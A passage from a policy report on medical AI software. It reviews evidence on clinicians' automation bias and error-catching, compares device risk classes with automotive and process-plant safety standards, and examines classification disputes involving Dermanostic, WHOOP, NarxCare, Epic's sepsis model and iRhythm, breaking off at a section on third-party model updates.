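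Explanations do not reliably help either. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

### Do experienced doctors resist?

The best-known evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the study, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions, and wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. Among 623 lay people given the simpler task of telling melanomas from moles, wrong suggestions with a language model's explanation cut accuracy by 21 points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from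 the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

This may overstate the physicians' resistance. Without help, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so few had a correct answer to abandon. Medical students given the same task relied on the software more than the physicians did, which is more informative.

The physicians also resisted the software less when they saw its answer before forming their own. When the answer came with a language model's explanation, seeing it first raised the share of fully deferential physicians, those who were right only when the software was right, by 19 percentage points. An obvious remedy is to hide the output until the physician has committed to an answer.

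*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested that remedy with 70 US physicians and found no advantage. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that saw it second. The two results are compatible, because seeing the answer first probably helps on average if the software is usually right and does the most harm when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their averages mainly reflect good advice.

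Their trial also found that the AI's second opinions partly repeated the physician's own. When the AI read the physician's three diagnoses before giving its own list, the list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI gave its list first, that happened in 3% of cases.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists did much better. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, which is close to the rate in the hospital example. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the software's mistake. These figures don't give an exact catch rate, because they leave out cases where the pathologist would have been wrong without the software. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts generally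 follow wrong advice.

Sánchez suggests that such differences arise because a doctor can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

Doctors also defer to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice was about equally harmful whether physicians thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more willing to overturn an AI's wrong first reading than a colleague's. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

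Dratsch and colleagues ran one of the two 2023 studies that prompted much of this work. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

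Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from 73%. Marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model recovered only about 2 of those points. Newer trials confirm that wrong advice does harm, but the size of the effect varies widely with the task, the display and the doctor, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to any particular product.

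### Missing what the software did not flag

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion makes an error of commission. As *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains, she makes an error of omission if she fails to act because nothing prompted her to. Omissions are harder to study because there is no bad advice to reject.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with commercial AI software. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these when working alone and 39% when using the software. They also fixed their eyes on the images slightly less often when using the software.

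On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly flagged, the same readers correctly cleared 21% when reading alone and 39% with the software. So these experienced readers were quite willing to doubt a flag, but much less willing to doubt the software when it flagged nothing.

Ten readers is a small sample, and the software missed far more of these cancers than it would in ordinary screening. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI. The fixed order probably doesn't explain the fall, because seeing a mammogram a second time should, if anything, make a cancer easier to find.

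*MDEF-AI* calls this tendency "AI omission trust" and argues that it grows as the software's reputation improves. The trust is rational up to a point. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients and 125 strokes, the software leaves about 810 scans unflagged, and about 10 of those show a stroke. The chance that a scan shows a stroke therefore falls from 12.5% before the software runs to about 1.2% if no flag appears. A radiologist who is a little less vigilant with an unflagged scan is responding correctly to the evidence, but she is also more likely to miss one of the 10 strokes.

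Radiologists sometimes catch fractures that AI software misses. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which studied children with brittle bones, most of the readers disagreed with the software in 86 instances. They were right in 76 of these, including 52 in which the software had missed a fracture. These figures cover only disagreements, so they exclude any fracture that both the readers and the software missed.

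It isn't clear whether experiments with many errors overestimate or underestimate how well people catch errors in practice. Readers may try less hard in an experiment because nobody gets hurt if they miss something. But people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If the same holds for software errors, reviewers who see one error in 50 outputs will catch a smaller share than volunteers who see one in three.

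### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also catch fewer errors over time if software does the work that kept them in practice. The main evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

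The study was not randomised, and Sánchez notes that a change in the patients, the season or some wider trend could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, raised workload as another possibility. The centres did nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired doctors find less. Three months is rather short for an experienced specialist to lose a skill. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

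Sánchez's search found no other direct study of this kind, so deskilling is not established. There is better evidence that the AI helps while it is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the AI on might accept some loss of unaided skill, but it would have fewer people who could tell when the AI wasn't working properly.

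### The Swedish trial

The most important evidence for working with AI is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, software scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

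According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group without AI. Screening therefore found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

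These are very good results, and they come from real patients. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and counting them would inflate the 80.5%, so the rate of cancers found between screenings is a more reliable comparison. Those cancers were 12% less common with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

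The trial doesn't contradict Taib and colleagues. Suppose the software misses 20 of 100 cancers. Readers working without it find 71% of those 20 and miss about 6, while readers using it find 39% and miss about 12. Readers using the software therefore miss 6 more of those cancers, but if it helps them find 10 more among the other 80, they find 4 more overall.

### Tested and assumed combinations

The Swedish researchers tested a particular product with particular readers and rules about who read what. A maker who writes "for use under professional oversight" in the instructions is assuming that a combination works. Testing the person and the software separately can't establish this, although people usually assume that the two abilities add up. In the example of the 20 missed cancers, separate tests would predict 6 misses, but there would be 12 because the software changed how the readers looked.

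Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection for breast screening. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He argues that the clinician and the model should be evaluated as a pair.

Even a test on past cases can fail to show how an AI will perform on current ones. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports on an NHS evaluation of AI as the second reader. On old mammograms from 125,000 women, the AI raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000. When two London services tried it on 9,266 current cases, it at first recalled more women than the target allowed.

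Sánchez describes the one proper test of this sort for stroke software, a randomised trial at four US stroke centres. Automatic detection combined with group messaging brought forward the procedure to clear the artery by about 11 minutes. This is good evidence for alerts, but little evidence about reordered reading lists.

### How cars and process plants count the human check

Medical device law has no agreed way to turn a catch rate into a device class, but car engineers have used something similar for years. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, rates each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm (called controllability). Together, the three ratings set a safety level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

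| Controllability | People who could avoid the harm | Level for the most severe harm in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C0 | Practically everyone | None |

If medicine used this table, the hospital software would be at level D with a 40% catch rate and at level C with a 90% catch rate. COCIR's proposal to lower critical software by two classes if a professional oversees it looks generous, because a car maker gets a two-level reduction only if about 99% of drivers can cope.

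A regulator could also limit the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose a product qualified for the lower class only if no more than 50 dangerous errors per 10,000 outputs got past review. If the software made dangerous errors in 2% of its outputs, reviewers would have to catch at least 75% of them. The same software would therefore qualify with the better reviewers and fail with the weaker ones.

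Showing a high catch rate takes many trials. If 20 out of 20 test drivers handle a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 86%. Showing a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and showing 99% takes 299. Chanda and colleagues' finding on convincing citations is based on 23 decisions.

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries are more sceptical about people. They estimate how often an accident would happen without safeguards, then divide by a factor for each independent safeguard. Under common practice with IEC 61511, the industry's safety standard, an operator who responds to an alarm counts for a factor of 10 at most. If a tank would overflow once in 10 years without the operator's response, the engineers can assume at best one overflow in 100 years with it. If that is still too often, they have to add another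 safeguard, such as an automatic shut-off valve, because they can't assume a more attentive operator.

Even the factor of 10 applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, and the operator has training, a clear instruction and enough time to act. Under this rule, the hospital would have to assume that at least 20 of its 200 errors get past its doctors, however good they are. For many medical products it could not claim any reduction, because the software that makes the error is also the only thing that could raise the alarm.

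Comparing doctors with drivers is a bit unfair to doctors, because a driver feels the car swerve, while a wrong diagnosis looks much like a right one. This is a reason to expect doctors to catch a smaller share of errors, and therefore to give human review less credit in medicine unless someone has measured the catch rate.

### What real review needs

A person can be expected to catch errors only under certain conditions, and the hospital is as responsible as the maker for most of those conditions.

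- **Time.** The review has to come before the output takes effect, which rules out the reordered stroke list. It also has to fit into the working day. At five minutes each, 10,000 outputs take 833 hours, about half of one person's working year. A hospital that hasn't set aside those hours is not planning to review the outputs properly.
- **Information.** The reviewer needs something to check the output against, such as the scan itself or a laboratory result. People defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. She also needs to know how often the software is wrong in her own hospital, which she can't learn one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model that, in Sánchez's account, missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders finally tested it.
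- **Skill.** In the study by Xu and colleagues, the most deferential participants were also the least accurate on their own, so the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends practice with intentionally wrong recommendations.
- **Authority to disagree.** A doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects right advice may be liable for ignoring it, as Sánchez points out. She needs to be able to overrule the software without asking permission, and to record why. Disagreement isn't a virtue in itself, though. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the software's advice ended up with the right diagnosis only 32% of the time.
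- **A manageable error rate.** About 88% of the sepsis model's alerts were false, and staff who see that many false alarms learn to ignore them. Very rare errors are a problem too. If the hospital's software were wrong in 0.1% of outputs instead of 2%, its reviewers would meet fewer than one error a month, and staying alert for that is difficult.

Airports partly address the problem of rare errors by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they catch. A hospital could insert wrong AI outputs in the same way, provided the system reveals each one before anybody acts on it. The hospital could then measure how many its own reviewers catch instead of relying on a rate from an experiment.

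## Who decides the class, and what happens when it is disputed

The maker usually chooses a product's risk class, before any hospital has measured how many of the software's errors its staff catch. In the EU, the maker applies the classification rules to its own statement of intended purpose. If it chooses class IIa or higher, a notified body examines the product and can object to the class, but no notified body sees the reasoning behind a choice of class I. In the US, a maker that decides its software isn't a device can start selling it without telling the FDA.

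Several authorities can overrule the maker, but only after somebody notices the product. National authorities in the EU can challenge a class, and they settle disputes between makers and notified bodies. The European Commission can decide for the whole EU if a member state asks. The FDA can tell a company that its product is a device and take the company to court if it disagrees.

### What a lower class is worth

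Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024), a law firm's commentary on a German case, explains that a company certifying its own product in class I can gain a significant advantage over rivals that must pay a notified body and wait for its decision.

Suppose outside assessment would cost a maker €100,000, plus €400,000 in profit from delayed sales. Choosing class I would then save €500,000. If the chance of a successful challenge is 5%, losing would have to cost more than €10 million to make that choice unprofitable on average. Companies also worry about their reputations and lawsuits from injured patients, and many want to follow the law. But if challenges are rare, fines alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to choose the lower class.

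The rules are often unclear enough for honest people to disagree about a product's class, so a low class doesn't prove that a company is avoiding stricter oversight. Describing the product one way to regulators and another way to customers is stronger evidence. Rewording the intended purpose without changing the product is also suspicious, though a company may do that in good faith after learning that its first description was wrong.

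### Philips and the French certificate

Companies sometimes want their software to be classed as a medical device. From January 1, 2015, France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The certificate covered safety and good prescribing, but also matters such as the cost of treatment and who had funded the software. Philips France and Snitem, a trade association for device companies, asked France's highest administrative court to annul the requirement. They argued that at least some of this software was already a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. They also argued that member states may not obstruct the sale of CE-marked devices.

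The French court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether software that doesn't act in or on the human body could be a medical device. This was the first time the Court had to rule directly on stand-alone software, according to *Advocate General considers prescription support software to be a medical device* (Friedel and Goraya, 2017).

The Court of Justice agreed with the companies that such software could be a device. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), it held that software is a device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering in order to detect interactions, excessive doses or reasons not to give a drug. The software doesn't have to affect the body directly. Software that only stores, collects or transmits data is not a device, and neither is software that repeats the warnings in a drug's instructions.

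Once the prescribing function has its CE mark, a state can't demand another certificate for it. If a product also has modules with no medical purpose, device law covers only the medical ones, and the maker has to identify the boundaries between modules.

Under the ruling, the software's purpose determined whether it was a medical device, even if a doctor had the final say. Device status did not necessarily bring more scrutiny, though. Much stand-alone software was in class I under the EU directive of the time, so a company whose software counted as a device could replace an outside certificate with its own declaration that the software complied.

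### Two skin apps in Hamburg

The Hamburg dispute was about the device class of an app sold by the German company Dermanostic. Patients used the app to send photographs of a skin problem to a dermatologist and to fill in a questionnaire that varied with the type of problem they selected. The dermatologist then made a diagnosis and could prescribe treatment. Dermanostic had put the app in class I, and a rival, OnlineDoctor, sued it under competition law.

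Dermanostic won in January 2024 and lost on appeal in June. The appeal depended on the meaning of "provide" in Rule 11, which puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The appeal judges held that software can provide information without creating or analysing it. They added that the questionnaire influenced the diagnosis, because the patient's choice of problem determined the later questions.

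A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* sets out the objections to the court's reading. The patient provides the photographs, and the app only forwards them. Under that reading, any messaging service that doctors use for diagnosis could fall into class IIa. The dermatologist can also ask for better pictures, and a notified body cannot prevent her from misreading a good one. Some German academics think the court should first have asked whether the app was a device.

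The Philips ruling gives the last objection some support, because it excludes software that only transmits data. Dermanostic's app is a little different because its questionnaire changes, and a badly designed one could leave out the question that would have revealed a melanoma. That risk seems a better ground for the decision than the broad reading of "provide", which would also cover an app that sent only photographs, where the software adds very little risk of its own.

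One known mistake on the platform supports the critics, though a stricter class for the app might not have prevented it. According to DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit*, a German dermatologists' association reported that a doctor at Dermanostic had missed a melanoma in a consumer group's test. She mistook it for a benign change and advised seeing a doctor within three months.

The case also shows why a rival's lawsuit can be an awkward way to protect patients. OnlineDoctor's software was also in class I. It had entered the market under the old directive, and transitional rules let it stay there while the company sought class IIa certification. Both companies were bidding for a contract with a large health insurer. DocCheck suspects that OnlineDoctor was using device law to hurt a competitor. That is plausible, but it wouldn't make OnlineDoctor's legal argument wrong.

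After the judgment, Dermanostic continued to offer the app in class I, now for "improving patient management". The judgment worried other makers of telemedicine software. *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024), by the German digital-health association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, called it an obstacle to digital medicine.

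### WHOOP's blood pressure estimates

In 2025 WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that estimated users' blood pressure daily. The company told the FDA that the feature wasn't a medical device, because US law excludes software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, rejected this. The agency argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of disclaimers. The feature displayed its estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range, and WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". FDA also had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor high blood pressure.

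The letter's strongest argument was about harm. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who gets a falsely normal reading may have no reason to doubt it. If a doctor later measures a high value, both the doctor and the patient may attribute it to nerves at the clinic. The patient then goes untreated and could eventually have a stroke or heart failure.

The "inherent association" argument is weaker. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, points out that it would make bathroom scales medical devices, because weight is associated with diagnosing obesity. Karow, a consultant to device companies, also criticizes WHOOP for selling the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions the FDA had cleared as medical devices, while telling the agency that the feature had no medical purpose. Aktiia and Apple obtained clearance in 2025 for features related to blood pressure.

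In September 2025 the FDA repeated that blood pressure products need authorisation and fall outside its wellness policy, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* recounts. On January 6, 2026, it changed its position. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that wearables may now estimate blood pressure as wellness products if they meet certain conditions. Roberts and Deoras (2026), in *Refresh on General Wellness*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list them. The main ones are:

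- The sensor is non-invasive, and its technology poses no safety risk that would need specific regulatory controls.
- The maker intends the reading only for wellness and not as a substitute for an authorised device.
- The product does not prompt or guide medical treatment.
- Any values that resemble clinical ones are validated, for which the maker's own tests can be enough.

The FDA's examples of products that are not low-risk involve lasers, electrical stimulation and needles, all of which can injure the user directly. A wrong reading injures people indirectly, through what they do in response. Validation is the main protection against wrong readings, but nobody outside the company has to check the validation tests before the product is sold.

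The policy on notifications could make a product less useful in an emergency. A wellness wearable is allowed to tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but not to call the reading abnormal, name a condition or mention a clinical threshold. Someone with a dangerously high reading could therefore get only a vague suggestion, because a clear warning would make the wearable a regulated device.

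The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Krueger (2026), the official who had signed the warning, wrote to WHOOP in *Closeout Letter* that the agency did not intend to enforce device law against the feature "as modified". WHOOP described its changes as "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

Under its wellness policy, the FDA chooses not to examine whether products it considers low-risk are devices. It has therefore not ruled out that the feature is a device, and it could change its mind again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, adds that the guidance doesn't specifically address products that use AI, so the makers of AI analysis for wearables don't always know how the guidance applies to their products.

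WHOOP's original claim seems to reflect both unclear law and an attempt to avoid regulation. The law was unclear enough for the FDA to reverse its policy within six months, but WHOOP had no need to call its product medical-grade if it believed the product was purely for wellness.

### The NarxCare petition

NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, analyses state records of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. It gives patients three-digit risk scores, including one for overdose. More than half of US states used the software in 2023, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023).

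In April 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. It argued that NarxCare's scores had changed how doctors practise and kept patients from getting drugs they might need. Bamboo Health describes the product as "clinical decision support" that helps clinicians make better-informed decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market*.

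A doctor who relies on a NarxCare score that is too low may prescribe opioids to someone at risk of an overdose. If the score is too high, a patient in severe pain may lose a treatment that was working, and some of those patients turn to more dangerous drugs. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, describes the scoring algorithm as a proprietary "black box" that draws on many kinds of records. A doctor can look at the prescriptions behind a score but can't work out whether the score is right. NarxCare therefore seems unlikely to pass the independent-review test, although the FDA now tolerates some risk scores that meet its other criteria.

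The FDA never ruled on the question. Anson reported in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the agency rejected the petition on July 21 as "not within the scope" of the petition process. Inside Health Policy reported that the FDA had promised to use the nonprofit's information in an investigation, but the agency doesn't seem to have published a result.

### Epic's sepsis alert

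No formal dispute came first for Epic's sepsis model, the widely used model whose missed cases and false alarms were described earlier. Epic sells electronic health records, and its customers could switch on the model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had never reviewed the model.

Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the outside test in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

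Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about installation, but the researchers had used an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

The FDA later clarified its position in its 2022 guidance, which listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Software that gives urgent alerts remains a device under the 2026 version. In April 2024 the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, as the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis. It put the product in class II, so later products of the same type have a standard to meet.

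A premarket review of Epic's model would probably have required evidence of how well it worked. The review might still have missed part of the problem, because a model can perform well in the hospitals that helped develop it and badly elsewhere. Epic's customers could have tested the model themselves, and the Michigan study suggests that more of them should have.

### Ways to challenge a class

| Remedy | Who starts it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
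|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor lawsuit | A rival | The rival knows the market and has a reason to act | The rival picks its target for commercial reasons |
| Warning letter | The regulator | It is public and can lead to seizure or a court order | The regulator has to notice the product, and may change its policy |
| Petition | Anyone | It can draw attention to people who are being harmed | It can't force the regulator to act |
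| Advance ruling | The maker | It settles the class before patients use the product | A maker that wants to avoid scrutiny won't ask |
| Public register of reasons | The maker, if the law requires it | Outsiders can find doubtful decisions | Makers may write as little as possible |

Competitors can sue in Germany because selling a device in too low a class can count as unfair competition. US device law leaves enforcement to the government, though a company can sue a rival for false advertising or petition the FDA. Companies that have paid for clearance have an obvious interest in making others pay too. In August 2024, the founder of Spark Biomedical, a device company, asked the agency to enforce "proper regulation" of wellness devices, according to FDA's *CDRH Petitions*.

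A warning letter is faster than a lawsuit, but WHOOP kept the feature on sale throughout the dispute. For a company with enough money and political access, a warning letter can start a negotiation, whereas a small firm is more likely to withdraw the product.

Advance rulings are the most useful remedy when a product's class is genuinely unclear. Viz.ai asked the FDA to classify its stroke alert before selling it and got an answer in about five months. The agency published its reasons, so makers of similar products could see what it expected. A US company can also ask the FDA for an informal opinion on which class would apply, but other companies usually don't learn the answer.

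Public registers could help with the cases that nobody notices. The EU's device database lists a product's class but not the maker's reasons. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required a company to register a short summary of its grounds if it considered a system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III exempt from the strict duties. If the same rule applied to medical software, a researcher could search for every class I product whose maker claims it only transmits data and compare that claim with the maker's advertising.

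### What the disputes leave out

Most of these disputes were about the software's purpose and had little to do with how well people could check its output. A dermatologist made every diagnosis on Dermanostic's app, but the appeal court still required class IIa. The harm test had more influence, but it didn't give consistent results. The FDA called blood pressure estimates "not a low-risk function" in July 2025 and accepted some of them as low-risk in January 2026, although a wrong reading had the same medical consequences.

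All five products gave information to a person who then decided what to do, so any autonomy scale would have placed them together near the bottom, even though Epic's alert concerned a condition that can kill within hours and WHOOP's estimate concerned one that usually does its damage over years. None of the disputes was about whether the software was a safety component, because each product was sold in its own right or for its own medical function.

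Five disputes are also a poor guide to how often makers choose the wrong class. Dermanostic had a rival with a contract at stake, WHOOP was famous, and NarxCare affected patients in many states. A little-known class I program used at a dozen clinics may have no rival or campaign group watching it. Mistakes in the other direction are even harder to see, because a company that picks too high a class just pays the extra cost or abandons the product.

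The same five disputes could have surfaced whether makers had misclassified 10 products or 10,000. A regulator could estimate the misclassification rate much better by drawing a random sample of class I software and having independent assessors classify each product again. If they checked 200 products and disagreed with the maker on 30, the rate would be about 15%, with a margin of roughly five points either way. The assessors would also disagree with one another about some products, which would help show how much of the problem is avoidance and how much is unclear law.

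## When a function changes after it is deployed

A product can start in the right class and end up in the wrong one. Function creep is the growth of a product's actual use or abilities beyond those for which anyone assessed it. It happens in four main ways:

- Users rely on the tool for more than the regulator cleared it for.
- The maker adds features or sells the product for new patients.
- Another company updates a model that the product runs on.
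- An open-ended conversation moves from information to instruction.

### Label or actual use?

Regulators mostly classify software by its maker's stated purpose. The opposing view is that they should classify it by how it is actually used. Suppose 100 hospitals buy a program that sorts scans, and doctors in 60 of them come to treat an unflagged scan as clear. Those 60 hospitals are then using the program as a diagnostic test that nobody has assessed. A warning on the label against relying on the program does not protect a patient whose stroke it misses.

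The maker may also be the only party that can see how all 100 hospitals use the program, and it earns money from use beyond the label. If oversight depends only on the label, the maker benefits from writing a narrow one and not checking how hospitals use the program.

Makers reply that they can't police every user. A program that flags scans can't record what a doctor concluded from a missing flag. Doctors may also use products outside their labels, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* points out, and some of that use is good medicine. If a device's worst use determined its risk class, a few careless hospitals could put a maker in breach of the law even though its own conduct hadn't changed. US law largely accepts this reply. Under an FDA regulation revised in 2021, a maker's knowledge of how health professionals use its device does not by itself show that the maker intends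 that use.

The reply is a stronger objection to automatic punishment than to a duty to reassess. A maker that learns that many customers misread its product can redesign the screen or test the product for how people actually use it. Under EU device law, makers must already consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess risk. A sensible compromise is to set the class by the label at launch and require a new assessment if evidence shows that many people use the product differently.

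### Stroke software as a diagnostic aid

In 2022 the FDA sent doctors a letter reminding them that stroke-imaging software only prioritises scans. This is the closest real counterpart to those 60 hospitals. The letter is evidence of confusion, but the FDA gave no count of hospitals or injured patients, so we can't tell from it how often doctors used a missing flag to rule out a stroke.

The agency also warned that a maker may have designed and tested its product for only some of the brain's arteries. A doctor who takes the absence of a flag to mean that no artery is blocked could be relying on software that its maker never tested on the blocked artery.

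This sort of misuse can make the software's errors far more harmful without making them more frequent. Suppose a stroke doctor normally opens every suspected case within 10 minutes. If she stops opening scans the software hasn't flagged, a patient with a missed stroke has to wait about 126 minutes for the radiologist in the moderately busy clinic from the earlier example.

Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* reports that Vivek Bansal, a doctor, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for patients under tight time constraints. If so, the FDA's letter won't help much, because it doesn't give anyone more time. In July 2023, the FDA added a study of real-world performance to the letter but left its advice unchanged.

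### A heart monitor for sicker patients

Makers can widen a device's use themselves through their marketing. iRhythm sells the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and transmits abnormal rhythms to a monitoring centre. The FDA had cleared it for long-term monitoring of patients who were not in critical care and didn't need real-time monitoring, but iRhythm marketed it as suitable for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring".

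The FDA objected in a warning letter of May 25, 2023 (*iRhythm Technologies, Inc*, 2023). It held that high-risk patients were a new population, for which the company needed a new clearance. These patients are more likely to have a heart rhythm that can kill them without prompt treatment.

The monitor also had a limit that mattered much more for these patients. It could transmit only 100 events that the patient triggered and 500 that the software detected, and then it stopped sending data for review. The instructions didn't tell doctors about the limit. A low-risk patient could probably wait for the final report, after wearing the patch, but a high-risk patient might not survive until then. Sicker patients presumably also reach the limit sooner. A patient with 100 detected events a day would reach it in five days.

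iRhythm expected patients to reach the limit only rarely, but it happened more often than that. FDA inspectors found complaints about the problem going back to at least 2019, which included two deaths and serious abnormal rhythms that nobody had reported to the doctors. In one complaint that the FDA inspectors cited, a patient died while wearing the monitor and the prescribing practice received no immediate notice of the fatal rhythm. The complaints don't establish that a prompt alert would have saved anyone.

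The company replied that the limit was a design limitation, not a defect. It offered to delete "high-risk" and advertise "near real time cardiac event monitoring" instead. The FDA rejected this wording because it still implied timely warning of life-threatening rhythms.

iRhythm had also changed the product's hardware and software without a new clearance. When it adjusted an algorithm in September 2019, it recorded that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA thought the company needed data from patients to know that. This seems right, especially since the company's own view of what was significant determined whether anyone outside would check.

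### Note-taking tools that expand

New features often arrive in small steps. An ambient scribe, for example, starts by drafting the doctor's note from what is said in a consultation, which is clerical work. Later versions may summarise the visit, propose billing codes, suggest a diagnosis and draft orders for tests. Each step looks minor, but by the end the software is giving medical advice.

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, reported in 2025 that some of these products were proposing diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not mentioned. It regards such products as medical devices, unlike those that only transcribe. There is little public evidence on how many patients this has affected or whether it has hurt any.

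Programs that propose billing codes are hard to classify as safety-critical or not. Suppose a patient mentions swollen ankles and breathlessness, and the program proposes the code for heart failure. The doctor accepts it to finish the paperwork. The next doctor sees "heart failure" in the record and treats it as a diagnosis, although the maker never claimed that the program could diagnose anyone.

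Companies already regulated under device law also add features. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and makes personalised wellness recommendations, MedTech Dive reported. Dexcom said the feature didn't need a premarket submission. That may well be correct for general advice about meals and sleep, but it would be harder to defend if a later version told users what a particular reading meant for their health.

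### Updates by another company

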